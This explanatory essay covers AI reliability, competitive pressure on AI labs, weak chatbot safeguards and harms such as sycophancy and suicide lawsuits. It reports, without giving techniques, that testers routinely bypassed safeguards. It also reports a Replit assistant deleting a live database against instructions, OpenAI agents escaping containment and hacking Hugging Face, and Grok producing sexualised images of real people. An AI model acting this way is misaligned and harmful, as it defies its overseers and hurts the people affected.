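Mathematics has the strictest checkers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had worked on with Claude, the company's language model. Instead of a paper, he published about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library had certified the result.

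The proof checker Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, so it rejects steps that merely sound right. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument is convincing. In Wooldridge's terms, a language model generates the proposed steps, and algorithmic intelligence is used to determine whether they are valid.

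With a checker like that, the model can succeed even if it is wrong nearly all the time. If one attempt in a thousand at some step is valid, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one that passes. The failed attempts only use up computing time, so nobody has to predict them.

The checker still needs checking. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, goes through the four tests that the proof had to pass, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days before its release:

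1. The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can't judge this, but experts had already examined the version in its library.
2. The whole code must compile. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code must prove that statement, with no altered definition or extra assumption hidden among the 17 million lines. Two separate tools confirmed this.
4. The result must not depend on a bug in Lean, whose core has had one before. Several independently written checkers went through the proof, and one accepted it in under 28 minutes.

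Few other kinds of work allow this. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) gives an idea of what is lost without it. The study used 21 models and 16 tests to calculate how well a user would do with a perfect judge to pick the best answer. Choosing the best model for each question cut errors by 54%, and choosing among repeated attempts as well raised the reduction to 82%. The models had therefore often produced the right answer, but the study's judge already knew the answers, and a user with a real question has no such judge.

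Software tests catch many faults, but only the kinds that somebody thought to test for. A partial check would be easy to build for some jobs. In the airline tasks, for example, the most common violation that Rabanser and colleagues found was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An ordinary program could compare many refunds with the fare paid before any money moved.

No program can certify that a decision to buy a rival company is correct, and the same is true of much legal advice and many diagnoses. Their correctness depends on facts that nobody has fully written down, and often the outcome is the first reliable check. A person can review the work, and Rabanser and colleagues credit human review with making coding assistants useful despite their errors. But a busy reviewer tends to let through a false answer that is fluently written.

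Review also has to come before the action. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The mistake was obvious to anyone who looked, but the database had already been deleted.

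## Does competition make companies release AI too early?

Wooldridge thinks AI companies release their products too early because they are competing for customers. *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026) reports his view that firms are desperate to win customers before they fully understand what their products can do or how they might fail. Another version of the report, The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), quotes him calling a Hindenburg moment "very plausible" as companies rush out more advanced tools.

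Wooldridge's evidence was that users can easily bypass chatbots' guardrails, which he took as a sign that companies put commercial incentives ahead of caution. This is weak evidence that companies release AI too early, because the guardrails might be just as easy to bypass after another year of work.

People who run the companies also complain about the pressure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a Stanford audience in June 2026 that AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, according to McDowell (2026), and worried about a "race to the bottom". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the same phrase three months later in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI expressed concern in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".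 Company leaders know the pressure first-hand, but they have a reason to emphasise it, because if a race causes the haste, no single company is responsible for it.

### A race that neither firm wants

Suppose two firms are about to launch similar products. Each can be cautious and test its product fully, or rush. The table shows their profits in invented units, with firm A's profit first.

| | Firm B is cautious | Firm B rushes |
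|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is cautious** | 3 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| **Firm A rushes** | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

If B is cautious, A earns 3 by being cautious too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 1 by being cautious and 2 by rushing. So A always earns 1 more by rushing, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore rush and earn 2 each, though they would earn 3 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all would do better if all cooperated.

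Three months after his warning, Wooldridge published *Life Lessons from Game Theory*, a popular book on this kind of reasoning. Hertford College describes it as a hopeful book of 21 lessons, meant to correct the idea that game theory is only about conflict and greed. Its examples include overfishing in the Atlantic and advertising wars between big brands, and both can follow the pattern in the table. Each boat gains by catching more fish, but if every boat does so, the fish run out. Much of the book is about what makes cooperation possible, so Wooldridge presumably doesn't think races like this are inevitable.

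Repeated competition can keep both firms cautious. Suppose the two firms launch a new product every year, and each stays cautious until the other rushes, then rushes every year after that. A firm that rushes first gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. Caution is worth it if the firm values each year's profit at least half as much as the profit of the year before. But repetition doesn't help if the firms expect one launch to decide who dominates the market, because then the later years hardly matter. It also doesn't help if neither firm can see how much testing the other has done.

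### When every firm would pay for a disaster

The table leaves out the disaster that Wooldridge fears. Suppose each firm that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and that every firm would lose an amount *D* in a disaster, whichever firm caused it. Rushing still earns a firm 1 more, but the added risk also makes that firm lose 0.1 × *D* on average.

| Cost of a disaster to each firm | Both cautious | One rushes (rushing firm first) | Both rush |
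|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 5 | 3 and 3 | 3.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| 20 | 3 and 3 | 2 and −1 | −2 and −2 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm still gains 0.5 by rushing when *D* is 5, but loses 1 when *D* is 20. Rushing and being cautious leave it equally well off when *D* is 10. Above that, a selfish firm would be cautious even if its rival was not.

A Hindenburg moment would be a very large *D*, since every AI company would lose its market. But the more firms believe that one disaster could destroy the whole industry, the less reason they have to rush. Wooldridge's warning about such a disaster therefore weakens his claim that competition makes firms release AI too early. Both can be true only if firms ignore or escape some of the danger, which they might do in several ways.

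Firms might doubt that the risk is so high. A firm that thinks rushing adds only 2 percentage points to the risk will rush unless *D* is above 50. Firms might also discount the loss from a disaster, because the profit comes this year and the disaster may come in ten years. If a firm values money in ten years' time at half its value today, the threshold for *D* doubles from 10 to 20.

Other people might also bear most of the damage. If a disaster does 100 units of damage, but passengers, patients or taxpayers bear 92 of them and the two firms only 4 each, each firm still gains by rushing. A firm also can't lose more than it owns, so a small company may take a risk that a large one would avoid.

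A firm might think that its own caution would make little difference. Suppose its rivals have already made a disaster 90% likely, and its own product, if rushed, has an independent 10% chance of causing one. Rushing raises the total chance from 90% to 91%. The firm may as well rush if a disaster would cost it no more than 100 times what it gains by rushing.

### What the race models add

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a more realistic version of this problem, an influential 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each developer has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety. Cutting safety makes a developer more likely to win the race, but it also encourages competitors to do the same. Once the race is over, the chance of disaster depends on how much safety was sacrificed.

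The economist Li Gan estimated how much faster a race might go in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three, and the company that gets ahead wins a commercial prize. Each company keeps speeding up as long as the time saved is worth more to it than the added danger. It would accept one more month of delay only if this cut the total hazard by at least:

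*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N*, the number of companies, is 3, and *r*, the rate at which they discount future profits, is 0.25% a month. The first part is therefore 0.75%. It would be 0.25% if each company counted all the danger it created instead of a third of it. The second part, which comes from the contest for the prize, is about 7.5%. It depends on how much a lead improves a company's chances (*κ*, about 0.075) and on the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner (*π*, set at a half). The two parts add up to about 8.3%, which is 33 times the figure for companies following a common rule.

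With these numbers, the racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 6%. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that the companies would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. The gap was much smaller when Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe, which a common rule cut to about 4%.

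In the simple table, whether a firm rushes depends on whether *D* is above 10. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the better firm's product gets ahead of safety, both firms risk losing everything. At low risk they always race, and at high risk they can't sustain a race. In a middle range that the table lacks, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects from the other.

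In the model, both firms would do better by moving together at the speed of safety research than by racing when the risk of disaster is above (1 − *g*) times the rate at which profits grow if both advance at full speed. If that growth is 20% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the threshold is a 10% risk of disaster a year, after adjusting for how the risk builds up. Firms may still race above this level because neither trusts the other to slow down. Secrecy makes trust harder because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

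People behave a little like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was simplified, though, and participants did not have to answer to regulators or customers.

The models also differ from Wooldridge's warning because most of them are about how fast companies *develop* AI, whereas he complains that companies *release* it before testing it properly. A company can develop a powerful system quickly and then keep it in the laboratory for months, or spend years on a modest system and release it with hardly any testing.

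### Evidence of shorter testing

The best-known evidence of hasty release is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess some of its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. If that is typical, a test lasting a few days could miss a lot. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. It may have, since a program can run tests overnight that once took a team weeks. But presumably nobody had thought to test for the dangerous abilities that took two months to find, so automated tests might have missed them too.

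Companies have also released models without first publishing safety reports. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a report on its safety until weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not among the company's most advanced models. When a report comes out late, outsiders can't check the tests before people start using the product, even though the testing itself may have been done on time.

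The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on their safety practices. In December 2025 its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta and xAI got a D. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and it bases its grades partly on what companies choose to publish, so a secretive company may score worse than its testing deserves. The grades also don't show whether competition caused the low scores.

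In a more recent case, OpenAI executives brushed aside safety concerns raised inside the company, according to a September 2026 New York Times report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Months later, the company's models began hacking outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. This is probably the most serious sign of haste, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation, so the break-in was a failure to contain an AI system during development rather than the release of an untested product.

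The evidence makes it likely that companies have sometimes cut testing short. It is much harder to show that competition was the reason, because nobody can see what the same company would have done without rivals. It is also much harder to show that a longer test would have caught a particular fault.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The clearest evidence that competition matters is in the companies' own safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change, and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even so, the policy lets one company's caution depend on another's, which is the same reasoning as in the table.

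In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others pressed ahead, the world might end up less safe. It kept other commitments, including one to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

Gan's model partly supports this argument. If one of the three companies slows down to the speed of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring. To get Anthropic's result, the company that pauses would have to be much safer than its rivals, so that its pause left AI development to less safe companies. Anthropic believes it is that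 much safer, but any of its rivals might believe the same about themselves.

A promise to pause is most useful when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. If the company can drop the promise as soon as its competitors get ahead, they have no reason to rely on it, and it does little to slow the race to release AI.

### Reasons to hold back

Companies do sometimes delay or limit a release. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. It had few commercial competitors then, so it lost little by waiting. A better test of caution came in April 2026, when competition was intense. Anthropic at first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. But Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in this area, and in the laboratory experiment the players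 who had fallen behind took more risks.

OpenAI has also slowed down. In September 2026, a headline alongside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the company was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it had not given up on growth. Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

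Google DeepMind's team working on the safety of advanced AI said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people, but it dissolved the team less than a year later.

More safety research may also encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power used for safety rose from 5% to 25%, the racing companies raised the share used for capabilities from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still fell from 75% to 54%, but it was only 4% when companies made the same safety effort under a common rule.

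Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid failure. A bank that loses money because of a chatbot's mistake may switch to another supplier, or sue. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Tsoy modelled a market in which one company provides a language model and several others build products on it. Competition generally made the product companies spend more on safety than would have been best for the industry's profits, because safety helped them win customers. The model's provider could spend too little, because it did not receive the full benefit of making the model safer. A fault in the model could then affect all the products at once.

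Competition therefore pushes companies both to release AI early and to make it safer. Customers can reward safety when they can judge it, such as when a business tests a customer-service agent before buying it. But few customers could detect a rare model fault that only shows up after millions of uses, so in that case a company gains more from launching first.

### Required testing and liability

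One remedy is to make cautious testing compulsory, so that companies don't fall behind by taking their time. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to require tests and audits of the most advanced models, as it does for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and to block or reverse the release of any that failed.

A rule only works if companies that break it are likely to get caught. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes that risk in a race model. Teams divide a market in proportion to their speed, and careful teams pay for safety measures. An unsafe team moves faster but earns nothing if it is caught. Suppose two teams share a market worth 10, safety costs 1, and cutting corners makes a team one and a half times as fast. If both are careful, each earns 5 − 1 = 4. If one cuts corners and isn't caught, it earns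 6. With a 20% chance of being caught, it earns 4.8 on average, which is more than it would earn by being careful. With a 50% chance, it earns only 3. In this example, inspectors need to catch more than a third of cheats to make being careful more profitable.

Critics suspect that large companies want such rules for their own benefit. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares these companies to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs can't afford it. This is a reasonable worry, especially for small firms and for developers who give their models away. Regulators could reduce it by testing only the most powerful systems, but they would then miss weaker systems used for dangerous tasks, such as controlling a car.

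Liability is another way to change a company's incentives. If the law made a company pay for all the harm its product did, it would bear the 92 units of damage that fell on other people in the earlier example, and could then decide for itself how much testing was worthwhile. But courts may take years to decide who was at fault, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than its assets. Requiring insurance would help with the second problem, since an insurer would want to see the tests before setting a price.

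### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Companies could also agree to be careful. In the table, a binding agreement would raise each firm's profit from 2 to 3. Amodei proposed something like this on 12 September 2026, when he wrote that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed the same day, as quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*, and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also responded favourably.

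Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, which would make subscriptions worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

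Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the company's policy chief then confirmed that its work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and Fortune reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

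Such agreements are legally suspect because they can hurt customers. Two shops that cut their prices to win customers are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if they agreed to keep prices high, but their customers would pay more. The table lists only the firms' profits, so it doesn't show whether the public would gain from an agreement. Customers lose if the agreement merely delays better products, but they gain if it prevents a disaster whose harm would fall mostly on them.

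Agreements on safety standards may be easier to defend than agreements on release dates. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting are weighed against the harm to competition. A shared method for testing whether an agent obeys instructions could plausibly be judged this way. A promise to release no new model before a certain date looks much more like the shops' agreement on prices.

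The Trump administration tried a different approach on 29 September, when six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Better audits could reduce the number of badly tested products, which Wooldridge complained about, but a company that skips the audits still gains the same advantage over its rivals as before.

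Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for new laws, which include compulsory testing, evaluators based inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such laws would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

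But American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making AI safe would probably take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would need an agreement with each other.

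## How weak are chatbot safeguards, and what harm has followed?

Wooldridge criticised chatbot safeguards long before he compared AI to the Hindenburg. Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, reports his example of a teenager who has medical symptoms, is too embarrassed to see a doctor and asks a chatbot instead. Responsible companies would try to block such questions, he said, but "it's not hard to get around those guardrails", and many other companies would not be responsible. He predicted that people would die because of products that "aren't properly safeguarded".

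Government testers have since confirmed that people can get around the safeguards, and families have sued chatbot companies over several deaths. But bypassed safeguards explain less of the harm than Wooldridge's example suggests. In much of the harm reported so far, the safeguard was missing, too weak, or less effective in a long conversation, so nobody had to bypass it.

### Why any text is hard to police

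Developers can add safeguards at several stages. They can remove dangerous material from a model's training text, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter both users' messages and the model's answers, and watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Bengio and colleagues call this layering "defence-in-depth" and conclude that no combination of layers is perfectly reliable.

Layers of safeguards help most when they fail in different ways. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three. If the layers share a weakness, a request that gets past the first will probably get past the others.

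A chatbot is harder to secure than a cash machine because it accepts any text. An engineer could test all 10,000 four-digit PINs, but a chatbot user with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words could write 10⁶⁰ different strings of 20 words. Developers can test only a tiny fraction of these and must hope that the model treats the rest the same way. They also need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which companies fix one weakness and attackers look for the next. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

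The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is harmful. A question about the weak points in a country's epidemic plans could come from a health official or from someone hoping to start an epidemic. Filters therefore make mistakes, and blocking harmless requests annoys customers. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and a filter correctly classifies 99% of both harmful and harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it stops 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Loosening the filter will please far more people than it endangers, which gives a company a commercial reason to accept weaker protection.

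### How well safeguards hold

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stress-tests the safeguards of leading models with the companies' cooperation. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its experts found a general way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The models then answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

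The best safeguards are improving, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of the first and more than seven hours for the second. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". But the figure comes from one pair of systems and one subject, the misuse of biology, which is among those companies defend most heavily. AISI found much less progress on other subjects, and some systems answered some malicious requests even when no one tried to get past their safeguards.

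Safeguards vary widely between companies. AISI found that some very recent systems failed against basic, widely available attacks, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable models were not much safer, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The effort a company had put into its defences mattered most.

A later comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found a similar split among four models tested under identical conditions. Testers broke through the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Earlier, in spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) triggered the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and then got around all four, according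 to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These results don't necessarily conflict, because companies update their models often and a model that survives one test may fail against a more patient attacker.

The difference between companies' safeguards is better evidence for Wooldridge's point about commercial haste than the general weakness of safeguards. If a rival product on sale at the same time is much harder to misuse, the company with weaker safeguards could probably have done more before release. It may have been rushing, or it may have cared less about preventing misuse.

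Strong safeguards on the leading models also have a limited effect on what people can get from other models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall or fix the copies. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Good safeguards on closed models may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

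Agents are a harder problem because they can act on harmful instructions or on their own mistakes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a UN panel of 40 experts concluded that safeguards were "not advancing at the pace of capabilities", as quoted in Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). Its conclusion was about agents, so it doesn't contradict AISI's finding that some chatbots have become harder to misuse.

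Britain can measure these weaknesses but has little power to make companies fix them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. A company can refuse to let it test a model before release, or disagree with its findings and release the model anyway.

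### The Grok pictures

The most public failure of a chatbot's safeguards came a few weeks before Wooldridge's warning, and users needed no special skill to cause it. From late December 2025, people on the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or almost undressed. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly, including some pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

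X first restricted image requests on its network to paying subscribers, a step the British government called insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened an investigation two days later, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

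In the middle of the month, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The change didn't fully work. In early February, Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualised pictures even after its reporters had warned the chatbot that the people in them did not consent.

Other companies' image tools generally refused such requests, so xAI could have known how to prevent most of the harm before it launched the feature. The Grok case supports Wooldridge's complaint that companies release products without enough care. But it is a poor example of unpredictable failure, since campaigners had been warning about AI-made sexual images for years. The official response was also narrow, as Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but not its competitors.

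### Deaths and lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. Garcia argued that the company had designed a product that drew children into emotional and sexual relationships. Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

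OpenAI faced its first such case in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

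On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A chatbot might correctly suggest a helpline at first, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. Tests made up of single questions would not detect this problem. It is a serious weakness in a companion product, because the people who talk to it longest may be the ones who most need protection.

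The lawsuits present one side's case, usually with chat records that the family has chosen. Plaintiffs can more easily prove that a chatbot gave a terrible answer than that the person would otherwise have lived. A court may hold a company liable without fully settling whether the person would have lived, just as a car maker can be liable for a faulty seat belt when another driver caused the crash.

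Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. On 12 October 2026 the company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy, Futurism reported that month. The lawsuits may have contributed, as may the loss of younger users and competition from larger companies. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to a court's approval. Investors lost nearly all the company's former value, but the service is to keep running, so the outcome is less severe than the end of passenger airships.

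### Half a million people a week

In an article on the Hindenburg warning, Landymore says that more than half a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations that show signs of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. The number comes from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues apply this rate to about 700 million weekly users and get 490,000. OpenAI was claiming 800 million users by the time of its estimate, which would give 560,000.

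Such a small percentage is hard to measure. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just five healthy users in every 10,000, about five of every seven people it counted would be false alarms. The method could also miss people whose delusions sound reasonable in writing.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because many people in crisis would be using a chatbot for the same reasons as everyone else. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a random group of 700 million people would include more than 2 million with that illness alone. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition, though some research suggests that it can amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. These people also tend to use AI more heavily, so a simple comparison between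 heavy and light users would exaggerate any harm.

Researchers would need to follow similar people with different patterns of use over a long period to separate cause from coincidence, and most of the necessary data is available only to the companies. But developers don't need to settle the question before acting. Several hundred thousand people in crisis may be asking ChatGPT for advice each week, and a bad answer could hurt them whatever made them ill.

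### The Star Trek computer

Wooldridge blames part of the danger on chatbots designed to sound like people. He told Evans that users imagine "a mind on the other side of the screen" where there is only a statistical algorithm. He likes the *Star Trek* computer because it is willing to admit ignorance and speaks in a flat, mechanical voice. If AI spoke like that, he said, "You would never believe it was a human being."

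He also objects to flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*. It arises partly because the people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer those that agree with them. In a mild example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a haiku, and it praises the poem's haunting atmosphere without mentioning the extra syllable in the last line. Such agreement is more dangerous when a user believes the neighbours are conspiring against them.

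In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users too much. The company admitted that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. That August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less warm, but so many people complained that OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers. If only one company adopted the *Star Trek* voice, it might lose such customers to a friendlier rival.

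In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers more highly, so the harmful version would have scored better in customer ratings.

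Users can reduce flattery slightly by changing how they write. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Ask Don't Tell* that the phrasing of a message affects how flattering a model's replies are.

The evidence that a plain voice would prevent emotional reliance is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. At first, the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those using the neutral voice, the closest of the three to Wooldridge's ideal.

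People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. OpenAI data cited by Bengio and colleagues suggest that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

Warmth can also be useful. Over a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to AISI, and some studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness. The best evidence of benefit comes from products designed for treatment. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders used a specialist chatbot called Therabot, while 104 others were put on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average in the Therabot group, considerably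 more than in the waiting group. But staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, and the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist.

Bengio and colleagues say that specialist chatbots typically have a small to moderate benefit for depression, and note that people can use them at any hour. General chatbots are less dependable. In one evaluation, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handled the most and least dangerous questions about suicide consistently but differed on the ones in between. A cold, mechanical chatbot might have prevented some of the attachments described in the lawsuits, but it would probably also have driven away some people who would not have talked to anyone else.

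Wooldridge proposes two changes that developers could make separately. A chatbot could sound friendly and still admit that it doesn't know something, or disagree with a user who is wrong. The evidence against flattery is much stronger than the evidence against a pleasant voice.

### Harm without a spectacle

flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, a blog post written in reply to the warning, argues that Wooldridge is waiting for a disaster that is already happening. It points to an insurer's algorithm that denies medical claims, crashes involving Tesla's software, police reports containing evidence invented by AI, and chatbots that drive people towards suicide. The Hindenburg changed opinion, on this view, because people could not look away, while AI's victims suffer separately and companies settle with them quietly.

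The post doesn't estimate the total harm, and it groups together very different technologies and some disputed allegations. It is also unfair to Wooldridge, who complained in 2023 that talk of AI wiping out humanity could "suck all the air out of the room" and leave no time for "abuses and harms being caused right now". His prediction about deaths from poor safeguards was about this kind of scattered harm.

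Still, the objection shows a weakness in using the Hindenburg as a measure of danger. Thirty-six deaths in one fire make headlines around the world, but the same number spread across different towns over a year may not, even if one product contributed to all of them. Governments that wait for a single shocking event could overlook a larger number of scattered deaths.

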